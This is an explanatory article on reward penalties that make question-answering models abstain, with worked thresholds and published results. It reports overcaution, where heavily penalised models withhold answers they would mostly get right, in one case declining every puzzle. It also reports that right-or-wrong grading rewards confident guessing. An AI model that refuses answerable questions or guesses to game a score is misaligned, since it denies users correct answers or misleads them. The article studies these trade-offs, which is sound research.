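# Rewards that penalise wrong answers more than withheld ones, and what the caution costs users of question-answering systems

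## What does it mean to prefer a false rejection to a false acceptance?

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Early systems searched collections of documents, while most current ones are large language models, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. Either kind can give a wrong answer, and a system that is allowed to decline can also withhold a correct one. Many developers think a wrong answer is the worse failure, so they set up their systems to reply "I don't know" when an answer looks doubtful, which means that users miss some correct answers.

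Suppose a question-answering system is asked in which year Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize. The answer is 1911, but 1903, the year of her first, is an easy mistake. The system works out a candidate answer and then either shows it or declines.

| Candidate answer | The system shows it | The system declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 (right) | Right answer given | Right answer withheld: a **false rejection** |
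| 1903 (wrong) | Wrong answer given: a **false acceptance** | Wrong answer withheld |
| Any year at all, when the question has no true answer | Unsupported answer given: a **false acceptance** | Unsupported answer withheld |

The bottom row covers questions such as "In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" She won only two, so a system that names any year has accepted a false claim. The only good replies are to decline or to correct the question.

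The right-hand column is hard to fill in practice, because an evaluator sees only "I don't know". To find out whether the system withheld 1911 or 1903, someone has to make it answer anyway. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on this behaviour, has a similar table but uses a single cell for every answerable question that the model declined. One of the scores it collects from earlier work, for "over-conservativeness", counts that whole cell against the model, so withholding a wrong answer is penalised as much as withholding a correct one.

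### Names from identity checks

The two error names come from biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by fingerprint or face. Greg Fiumara, a fingerprint researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the mechanism in NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*. At set-up, a phone stores a mathematical template of its owner's finger. At each later attempt, it makes a new template, scores its similarity to the stored one, and unlocks if the score is above a threshold. A low threshold lets strangers in (false acceptance), while a high one makes it hard for the owner to get in (false rejection).

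The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in technology, publishes its certification rules in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). The rules define the false accept rate as the share of false identity claims that a system accepts, and the false reject rate as the share of true claims that it rejects. Laboratories must measure both at the same threshold. Otherwise, a vendor could report a low false accept rate from a strict setting and a low false reject rate from a lax one.

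Identity checks allow a much higher rate of false rejections than of false acceptances. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a system to match no more than one impostor in 10,000, and recommend that it reject fewer than 5% of legitimate users. At those limits, a legitimate user fails 500 times as often as an impostor succeeds. NIST accepts the imbalance because a rejected user can usually try again or sign in another way.

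Most of this carries over to questions and answers. A candidate answer is right or wrong, the system has only an imperfect score to judge it by, and a stricter setting reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The justification for strictness carries over less well, because how much harm a false rejection does depends on what the user can do next. Pressing a finger to the sensor again gives a fresh measurement, but asking the same question again may well bring the same "I don't know". NIST also requires providers to offer a non-biometric alternative every time, while chatbot users have no such guarantee.

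### Declining out of doubt and declining to avoid harm

Chatbots also decline requests that they could fulfil, such as a request for help with a poison, and Wen and colleagues call this "abstention" too. In the 2024 version of their survey, they describe the decision to decline as three tests, each with its own threshold: whether the question has an answer, whether the model is confident enough in its answer, and whether the question and answer are compatible with human values. The system declines if any test fails.

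Answerability and confidence concern the risk of being wrong, and abstention in the narrower sense means declining because of that risk. The human-values test concerns harm, and a correct answer can be the most harmful one. A working recipe for a nerve agent does more damage than a faulty one, and a penalty on wrong answers does not discourage a model from giving the working recipe. The two kinds of declining can look identical, though. A model that will not name a drug dose may be unsure of the number or may have been trained to avoid medical advice, and an evaluation that counts all refusals together will not distinguish the two.

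### Four measures

Suppose a system would get 62 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all. When its developers let it decline, it answers 70, getting 56 right and 14 wrong. Of the 30 it declines, it would have got 6 right and 24 wrong.

The system's *coverage*, the share of questions it answers, is 70%. Its *selective accuracy*, the share of those answers that are correct, is 56 out of 70, or 80%. Neither figure is much use alone. For example, a system that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 has a selective accuracy of 100%. The errors can also be expressed as rates, as in biometrics. The system with 70% coverage gives 14 of its 38 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 37%, and withholds 6 of its 62 right ones, a false rejection rate of 10%.

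How well a system chooses what to decline depends on its confidence, the probability it assigns to being right. Confidence can be good or bad in two respects. One is *calibration*, which means that stated confidence matches how often the system is right. If a model gives fifty answers 80% confidence each and forty are right, it is well calibrated at that level; if only thirty are right, it is overconfident. Wen and colleagues review studies which found that models tend to be overconfident when they put their confidence into words.

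*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, a model might give two right answers with confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs (all but 0.6 and 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Random confidence scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

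A model can be well calibrated but poor at discriminating between right and wrong answers, or the reverse. If the system above attached 62% confidence to all 100 of its answers, its calibration would be perfect, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to withhold. A model that attached 99% to all its right answers and 95% to all its wrong ones would be poorly calibrated, but a cut-off at 97% would catch every error. Discrimination therefore matters more for deciding when to decline, while calibration lets a developer pick the cut-off without trial and error.

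### What a reward does

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. A *reward function* is a rule that gives an answer a numerical score. In *reinforcement learning*, the model answers many questions, the reward function scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more probable.

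A rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else rewards guessing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. The usual remedy is a *three-way reward*, which papers call ternary. It gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. The *error penalty* λ is the number of correct answers that one wrong answer cancels. With λ at 1, the cautious system above scores 56 − 14 = 42 on its hundred questions, and answering everything would have scored 62 − 38 = 24. With λ at 0.1, answering everything would have scored higher, at 58.2 against 54.6.

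Much of the recent work trains with GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, a method that comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes its update as a comparison of several answers to a single question. The model samples a group of answers, the reward function scores each, and the algorithm computes an "advantage" for every answer:

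advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A reward's absolute size therefore matters less than how it compares with the other rewards in the group.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows what this means for abstention using a group of two responses, one "I don't know" and one wrong answer. Under a two-way reward of +1 for correct and −1 for everything else, both score −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. Under the three-way reward with λ at 1, the abstention scores 0 and the wrong answer −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for abstaining and −1 for the error. If the wrong answer is replaced with a correct one, the scores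 are 0 and +1, and the same "I don't know" has an advantage of −1.

An abstention always earns zero, so whether training encourages it depends on the other answers in its group. Wei and colleagues class any group with an abstention and at least one correct answer as one that penalises abstaining. This is a simplification. With λ at 1, a group with one right answer, one abstention and two wrong answers has a mean reward of −0.25, which gives the abstention a positive advantage of about 0.3. At this setting, GRPO encourages abstention when wrong answers outnumber right ones and discourages it when the reverse is true.

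*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all the answers receive the same reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) sample eight answers per question. If seven are wrong and one is an abstention, the abstention has an advantage of about 2.6; if four are wrong and four are abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of 1. The rare early abstentions on a hard question are therefore reinforced most strongly. If all eight answers are wrong, their advantages are zero because every reward equals the mean.

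### Two places to build the preference in

Developers can put the preference into the reward, as above. Training then makes the model itself cautious, and a user who gets "I don't know" has no setting to make it less cautious.

The alternative is to apply a threshold at deployment. The model produces an answer as usual, the system assigns it a confidence score, and ordinary code compares the score with a cut-off. The score may come from the model's word probabilities, its stated confidence, or how often repeated samples agree. If the candidate answer "1911" scores 0.72 and the cut-off is 0.8, the user sees "I don't know". A hospital and a quiz app can run the same model with different cut-offs, and either can change its cut-off in an afternoon. But if the scores distinguish poorly between right and wrong answers, the cut-off will reject nearly the same proportion of each.

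The two settings can express the same preference, since a penalty of λ makes answering worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above λ/(1+λ), which is 80% for a penalty of 4. Their effects can also combine, so a team that trains a model under a heavy penalty and then applies a strict cut-off may withhold many more answers than either choice implied. The reward method has its own weakness, because the grader that judges each answer during training can also make both errors, passing wrong answers and failing right ones.

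### Where the idea came from

The preference is older than language models. In *Issues, Tasks and Program Structures to Roadmap Research in Question & Answering*, Burger, Cardie and colleagues (2003) listed what users need from such systems and wrote, under accuracy, that "incorrect answers are worse than no answers". They did not specify how much worse. They also asked for methods to detect when the available data does not contain the answer. They ultimately aimed to serve the "high-end questioner", and placed the professional information analyst, who has other sources to turn to, at the top of their scale of users.

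*Learning When Not to Answer* (Godin, Kumar and Mittal, 2019) used a three-way reward to train a program that answers questions by following links through a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things. Asked for the capital of France, the program might step from France to its president, and from the president to the city where he lives. Earlier programs of this type always gave an answer, although in a sample of the graph behind Amazon's Alexa the correct answer could not be reached for 15.6% of questions. Godin and colleagues added a "no answer" step. Rewarding this step as much as a correct answer failed, because the program learnt to take it every time. They therefore gave it a reward of zero, with a positive reward for correct answers and a negative one for wrong answers.

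On a public test set, the program went from answering every question to answering 58% of them, and its selective accuracy rose from 25% to 40%. Correct answers fell only from 24.8 to 23.5 per hundred questions, while wrong ones fell from about 75 to 35. The ratio was even better on the Alexa data, where the program avoided roughly 50 errors for each correct answer lost. Both tests favoured caution, because the program started out wrong on at least three questions in four and so had many errors to avoid.

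After a search over possible values, Godin and colleagues settled on a surprisingly small penalty, with +10 for a correct answer and −0.1 for a wrong one, which makes λ just 0.01. When they cut the positive reward to 0.625, for a λ of 0.16, the program answered almost nothing, even though answering every question at its earlier accuracy of about 25% would still have scored above zero. This is probably because an untrained program rarely finds the right answer, so declining scores better from the start and the program stops searching before it has learnt to find answers.

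In 2025, Wei and colleagues used the three-way reward with GRPO to train language models. They set λ at 1, a hundred times the value that had worked best for the graph-walking program.

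## How does the penalty for a wrong answer decide when a model should answer?

An answer is worth giving when it scores more on average than abstaining. With Godin and colleagues' penalty of 0.01, this requires about a 1% chance of being right, compared with more than 50% under Wei and colleagues' penalty of 1.

### Deriving the answer threshold

Let p be the probability that the system's best candidate answer is right. The answer earns +1 with probability p and −λ with probability 1 − p, so its average score is

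p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever (1 + λ)p − λ is above zero. Moving λ to the other side and dividing by 1 + λ gives the *answer threshold*:

p > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ at 3, for example, the threshold is 75%. An answer that is 80% likely to be right scores 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 on average, so the model should give it. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain.

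| Error penalty λ | Answer threshold | Average score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 |

The threshold rises quickly at first and then flattens. Raising λ from 0 to 1 adds 50 percentage points, while raising it from 9 to 99 adds only 9 points.

An ideal test-taker who knows p and wants the highest score would use this threshold. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from the same formula in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* and prove that a model trained on the reward can end up far from this threshold.

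### Chow's reject rule

The rule is much older than language models. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits C. K. Chow with deriving it in 1957, though researchers more often cite Chow's 1970 paper. Chow studied pattern recognition, in which a program assigns an input, such as a scanned letter, to one of several classes.

Chow's version uses costs instead of points. A wrong classification has a cost of 1, a correct one has a cost of 0, and declining to classify has a cost of c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the resulting rule, which is to reject an input if its most probable class has a probability of 1 − c or less. This is equivalent to the answer threshold with λ = (1 − c)/c. For example, c = 0.25 corresponds to λ = 3, and both give a threshold of 75%.

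With only two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 50%, so a program never gains by rejecting if c is a half or more. Likewise, a model never gains by abstaining on a yes/no question if λ is 1 or less. Wei and colleagues' reward therefore gives a model no reason to abstain on yes/no questions, even when it can only guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so abstaining is better than guessing only if λ is above 1/3.

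### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so λ is zero and the threshold is too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one plausible answer must have some chance of being right.

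Kalai and colleagues then checked ten benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) that featured on prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems where a fix that does not work scores the same as an admission of uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, a fair reply that contains factual errors gets 5 or 6 and a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, so even there an abstention may score below a wrong answer.

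Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and some tests treat abstention differently. HELM, a large collection that supplied five of the ten, also includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. But developers use the prominent benchmarks to choose between versions of a model, so those benchmarks matter most for incentives.

Scoring models only on right answers can discourage caution, as an experiment from February 2026 shows. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA. They then had each model answer every question twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of questions, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. The more cautious version would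 therefore score ten points lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. If each wrong answer instead loses a point (λ = 1), caution raises the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models also gave fewer right answers but scored higher under the penalty.

### Writing the penalty into the question

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a *confidence target*, t, in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and explain that a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The penalty is the threshold formula solved for λ, so a target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 and a target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (For a target of 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, which is the value in the 2026 paper.)

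Several of India's national entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and candidates know the deduction before they start. Kalai and colleagues see two advantages in telling models the penalty too. First, the ideal penalty depends on the question, the application and the users, so developers are unlikely to agree on a single value, but a stated penalty is fair even if it is arbitrary. Second, if the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often will beat a cautious one when the penalty is low and lose to it when the penalty is high. If the penalty is stated, one model can adjust and do well in both cases.

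The 2026 paper also gives a version without deductions, in which a wrong answer scores 0 and an abstention scores t. If "I don't know" is worth 0.75 of a point, answering has the higher expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right, which is the same threshold as with a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold. Even a model that adjusts well to stated penalties needs a default for questions that come without one, and that default should depend on what users gain and lose.

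### Putting the user's loss into the formula

Suppose a right answer saves a user 10 minutes, a wrong answer costs an hour, and reading "I don't know" wastes one minute. Taking the right answer as the unit, λ is 6 and abstaining earns −0.1 instead of 0. In general, if abstaining earns a fixed amount r, answering is better when (1 + λ)p − λ is above r, which makes the threshold

(λ + r)/(1 + λ)

For this user the threshold is 5.9/7, or 84%, slightly below the 86% that λ alone would give. Abstaining can also have positive value, for instance when it sends a patient to a pharmacist who knows the answer. If r were 0.5, the same user's threshold would be 93%. If r were 1, the threshold would be 100%, so no uncertain answer would be worth giving. This is consistent with what happened when Godin and colleagues rewarded "no answer" as much as a correct one.

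Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, show that when the penalty λ is 1, the model should abstain if r, the reward for abstaining, is greater than 2p − 1. They also describe an earlier training scheme that keeps the penalty at 1 and sets r to 2t − 1. Under that scheme, the model should abstain when p is below t, so a developer can move the threshold by changing only the reward for abstaining.

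A false rejection may deserve a penalty of its own. The three-way reward already makes the system forgo a point when it withholds a right answer, but it treats this as no worse than withholding a wrong one. If withholding a right answer costs an extra ρ, abstaining earns −ρp on average. Answering is then better when (1 + λ)p − λ is above −ρp, and the threshold becomes

λ/(1 + λ + ρ)

With λ at 3 and ρ at 1, the threshold is 3/5, or 60%, instead of 75%. The extra cost has the same effect as dividing λ by 1 + ρ, which here halves the penalty to 1.5. If a developer considered only the harm of errors and set λ to 3, the model would withhold every answer between the 60% and 75% thresholds, though these users would be better off receiving them.

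Choosing ρ is harder. A user who sees only "I don't know" is equally inconvenienced whether the withheld answer was right or wrong, so that immediate inconvenience belongs in r. A separate ρ is justified by effects that depend on the withheld answer being right. For example, users may give up on a system that keeps declining questions they later find were easy.

The penalty also varies from one wrong answer to another. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for a lift, and note that overstating the limit is especially bad. A single λ can only be an average over such errors, so a system that applies it to both questions will be too cautious about the acronym or too ready to answer about the lift.

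### The break-even penalty

Many developers cannot put a number on λ, but they can count answers. When a system becomes more cautious, it loses some correct answers and avoids some wrong ones. The *break-even penalty* is the first number divided by the second:

break-even penalty = correct answers lost ÷ wrong answers avoided

A stricter setting is worthwhile only if λ, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a right one, is larger than the number of correct answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers avoided. If the setting loses 50 correct answers and avoids 25 wrong ones, it is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good.

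Consider a well-calibrated system with 1,000 questions, which it sorts by its confidence in each answer.

| Confidence | Questions | Right if answered | Wrong if answered | Break-even penalty for declining them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 20 | 19 |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 | 4 |
| 60% | 150 | 90 | 60 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 150 | 60 | 90 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0.11 |

At a λ of 1 the threshold is 50%, so the system answers the top three bands and gets 630 right and 120 wrong. At a λ of 9 the threshold is 90%, and it answers only the top band, getting 380 right and 20 wrong. Raising λ from 1 to 9 therefore loses 250 right answers and avoids 100 wrong ones, so the two settings score equally if a wrong answer loses 2.5 times as many points as a right answer earns.

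| What the system answers | Right | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 | Score at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 700 | 300 | 400 | −200 | −2,000 |
| Confidence above 50% | 630 | 120 | **510** | 270 | −450 |
| Confidence above 75% | 540 | 60 | 480 | **360** | 0 |
| Confidence above 90% | 380 | 20 | 360 | 320 | **200** |

Each penalty has its highest score at its own threshold. The λ = 3 column also shows how a break-even penalty can mislead. Tightening the cut-off from 50% to 90% raises the score from 270 to 320, because the penalty of 3 is above the break-even value of 2.5. But a cut-off of 75% would score 360, because only the 60% band is worth declining at this penalty. The break-even value averages the 1.5 right answers lost per error avoided in that band with the 4 lost in the 80% band.

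Break-even penalties allow real systems to be compared without confidence scores. In the closed version of the SimpleQA test, where the question does not mention any penalty, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini therefore gives 4.6 fewer right answers per hundred questions and 56 fewer wrong ones, so the two models score equally at a penalty of just 0.08. Almost anyone who minds wrong answers should prefer GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini is more accurate. At a λ of 1, however, both models score below zero, which is what a program that always abstained would score.

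The answer-twice safeguard was nearly as good a trade. Its break-even penalties, worked out from the published scores, are roughly 0.2 to 0.5 across the four models. If withholding a right answer carries the extra penalty ρ, all these figures must be multiplied by 1 + ρ, but they would still be at most 1 when ρ is 1.

Some developers limit the share of answers that can be wrong instead of choosing a penalty. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a method for cases where the penalty for withholding an answer is hard to specify. The system answers as many questions as possible while keeping the share of wrong answers at or below a target. With a target of 10%, the system with 1,000 questions can answer the top two bands, because 60 of those 600 answers are wrong. A 90% answer threshold is stricter and would exclude the 80% band. A requirement that a system be "90%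 accurate" could mean either rule, and in this example the 10% target allows 160 more right answers and 40 more wrong ones than the threshold.

When people have to handle the questions a system declines, their capacity also limits how many it can decline. If a help desk can handle only 400 of the 1,000 questions, the system must answer the other 600, however large the penalty for wrong answers.

### When the system's confidence is wrong

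The threshold formula uses the true probability of being right, but a real system has only an estimate, so it may answer too many or too few questions under the same penalty. Suppose that λ is 3 and the system estimates 80% for the questions in the 60% band. It then answers those 150 questions as well, and its score falls from 360 to 270. If it instead estimates 70% for the 80% band, it withholds 160 right answers to avoid 40 wrong ones, and its score falls to 320.

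When the penalty λ is high, a model can lose more points through overconfidence than through underconfidence. An overconfident model can lose up to λ points on a question, by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong, while an underconfident one can lose at most 1 point, by withholding an answer that was certain to be right.

Language models tend to be overconfident. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using the probability that a model gave to its chosen letter as its confidence. If these probabilities were calibrated, a model that answered only when its confidence was at least 95% would have at most a 5% chance of being wrong on each answer. The models were consistently overconfident, so the cut-off did not guarantee this, and the more accurate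 models were no better calibrated than the rest.

Those models are now old, but the four from the 2026 experiment had a similar problem. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to abstain every time. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign of strong overconfidence. The models could also have estimated their chances of being right fairly well but failed to apply the penalty properly. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

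A developer can often correct for overconfidence by moving the cut-off. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right 75% of the time, the correct cut-off for a λ of 3 is a stated 95%. Plaut and colleagues needed only 20 questions with known answers to choose a cut-off for each model, and abstaining below it substantially improved scores at penalties of 1 and 2. It is riskier to raise λ instead until the system seems cautious enough. A 95% cut-off requires a λ of 19, and if the developer keeps that setting after switching to a better-calibrated model, the system will withhold answers that are 90% likely to be right.

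A single correction may not be enough if a system is overconfident about chemistry and underconfident about history. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A question-answering system could similarly use a separate threshold for each subject.

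## How do models behave after training with these penalties?

To maximise its expected reward, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above λ/(1+λ). Trained models follow this rule only roughly. In most experiments, a penalty on wrong answers makes a model abstain more and make fewer errors, and a small penalty makes it withhold few answers that it would have got right. Larger penalties make it withhold many more of them. The effect also varies a lot between models, and the same reward can lead one to answer most questions and another to answer very few.

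### A penalty of 1 on factual questions

Wei and colleagues trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. (The "8B" and "7B" are sizes, in billions of adjustable internal numbers.) They trained one version of each model with the three-way reward, with λ set to 1, and another with a right-or-wrong reward, which scores an abstention −1, the same as an error. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, both with retrieved documents and from memory alone. The models trained with the right-or-wrong reward almost completely stopped abstaining.

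| Model | Right-or-wrong reward: right / wrong | Three-way reward: right / wrong | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% | 0.27 |
| Qwen, with documents | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% | 0.29 |
| Llama, from memory | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% | 0.13 |
| Qwen, from memory | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% | 0.17 |

With documents, Llama trained with the three-way reward gave 7.8 fewer right answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than the comparison model, which is a good trade at any λ above 0.27. It still did better on both counts than the untrained Llama, which got 37.7% right and 54.1% wrong. When answering from memory, the trained model got 31.0% right, against 32.1% before training, so the whole benefit came from declining to answer.

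Wei and colleagues say that their model is not over-conservative. They cite a subset of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, on which the model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. Abstaining on such questions is good behaviour, but it is weak evidence for the claim, because over-abstention would show up on questions that the model could have answered.

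The averages allow a rough check of whether the models were right to decline. With documents, Llama declined 36.8% of questions under the three-way reward and gave 7.8 points fewer right answers than under the right-or-wrong reward. If both versions do equally well on the questions that the three-way version answers, the lost right answers must all come from the questions it declined, so the right-or-wrong version gets about 21% of those right. The same calculation for Qwen gives about 22%. Both are far below the 50% threshold for a λ of 1, so most of the declining was justified, although the models may still have declined some questions that they should have answered.

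On the hardest test set, MuSiQue, where each question takes several steps, the model was not cautious enough. Llama with documents got 15.0% right and 15.9% wrong, slightly worse than abstaining every time. The caution did not spread to easier material. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model abstained only 2.7% of the time and got 84.6% right, up from 83.0% before training. A model trained with R-Tuning, which uses examples to teach a model to reply "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge, declined 91.3% of the same problems.

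The claim that the model is not over-conservative therefore holds up fairly well for users with a λ of 1, but this doesn't establish that 1 is the right penalty. Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with different rewards for abstaining and concluded from results on CRAG that a reward of zero is best.

| Reward for abstaining | Answer threshold | Right | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
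|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | **37.2** | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | **3.1** |

The evaluation score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. This matches the three-way reward when λ, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 1, so the score favours the model trained on that reward. The model that earned half a point for abstaining during training is better for a user with a λ of 3, who considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a right answer is good.

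### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the penalty in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They began with logic puzzles in which the model reads statements by five to seven islanders and must work out which are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. They trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for each penalty λ of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20.

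With no penalty, the model solved about 84% of the puzzles and got nearly all the rest wrong. With λ at 1, it solved 77.5%, declined 19.5% and got about 3% wrong. The break-even penalty, at which the two models would score the same, is roughly 0.5. Models trained with penalties from 1 to 5 declined 60–95% of the hard puzzles but only 5–10% of the easy ones.

Some of that may reflect the length limit. The penalty for a reply longer than 4,096 tokens was one and a half times the penalty for a wrong answer, and before training about 90% of replies to hard puzzles exceeded the limit. Giving up early was therefore a sensible way to avoid the largest penalty. In 59% of a sample of 44 abstentions, the stated reason was time or effort, with phrases such as "this is taking too long". The wording was much the same whether the abstention avoided an error or withheld a solution that a less cautious model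 often found, so a reader could not have used it to tell the two apart.

About 80 steps into its 312-step training run, the model with λ at 10 was declining 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 it was declining only 10% of them, but still more than 95% of the hard ones. A developer who stopped at step 80 would have concluded that a penalty of 10 makes a model useless.

With the penalty λ set to 20, the model ended up declining every puzzle and did not recover. This was a failure of training, because the model trained with λ at 10 would have scored 0.56 per puzzle under a penalty of 20, while declining everything scores 0.

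### Diminishing returns

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They tested each version on 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts at each. The last column below gives the break-even penalty for moving to each row from the one above it.

| λ in training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Break-even penalty of the step |
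|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | |
| 1 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 9.2 |
| 5 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 7.6 |

The first step avoids more than five wrong answers per hundred problems and loses fewer than one right answer. Part of the improvement is only better formatting, because badly formatted replies count as wrong and their share fell from 1.59% to 0.21%. Excluding those replies, the break-even penalty is still just 0.23.

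Raising λ further, from 1 to 10, is a worse trade. It avoids 3.5 wrong answers per hundred problems but loses 24.8 right ones, so it benefits only users for whom a wrong answer does more than about 7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Comparing only the first and last rows gives a break-even ratio of 2.9, which could suggest that a λ of 10 suits a user whose ratio is 4. That user would do much better with the model trained at a λ of 1.

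The problems the cautious models declined show the same pattern. For each cautious model, Mohamadi and colleagues took the problems it abstained on in at least half its attempts and checked how the model trained without a penalty did on them.

| λ in training | Problems mostly declined | Right when the no-penalty model answered them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 33.6% |
| 2 | 200 | 41.4% |
| 5 | 321 | 54.8% |
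| 10 | 878 | 75.2% |

With the penalty λ set at 10, three-quarters of the 878 answers withheld on these problems would have been right. The model was not necessarily too cautious, because at this penalty answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 91%, and answering all 878 with the no-penalty model would have scored far below zero. But the 878 surely include some problems that the model could solve nearly every time.

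The logic puzzles provide clear examples of both justified and unjustified refusals. The no-penalty model solved one puzzle in 87.5% of attempts, and the model with λ at 10 always declined it, which is correct by the formula. The no-penalty model solved another puzzle in every attempt, but the λ = 10 model declined it 72% of the time. In one of those refusals, it followed the same reasoning as the no-penalty model but declined to answer at the last step.

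### No model wins at every penalty

Since each model suits a different user, Mohamadi and colleagues scored every model under every penalty. The MATH results are in points per problem. They come from a single attempt at each problem, so they differ slightly from the percentages above.

| λ in training | Scored at λ = 0 | Scored at 1 | Scored at 2 | Scored at 5 | Scored at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
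| 0 | **0.890** | 0.781 | 0.671 | 0.344 | −0.202 |
| 1 | 0.883 | **0.818** | **0.753** | 0.558 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.809 | 0.749 | **0.571** | 0.273 |
| 5 | 0.841 | 0.785 | 0.729 | 0.561 | 0.282 |
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.615 | 0.591 | 0.516 | **0.392** |

No row is best in every column. In three of the five columns, the model trained at that column's penalty does best. In the other two, a model trained at a lower penalty does best, though by a hundredth of a point or less.

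The table also shows the effect of guessing λ wrong. The model trained at 1 is within 0.013 of the best score for every penalty from 0 to 5, and falls well behind only at 10. The model trained at 10 loses 0.16 to 0.25 points per problem for users with a λ of 2 or less. A developer who is unsure of the users' λ, but thinks it is probably no more than 5, would therefore do better to train this model at 1. Differences were larger on the logic puzzles, where the model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 at a penalty of 20.

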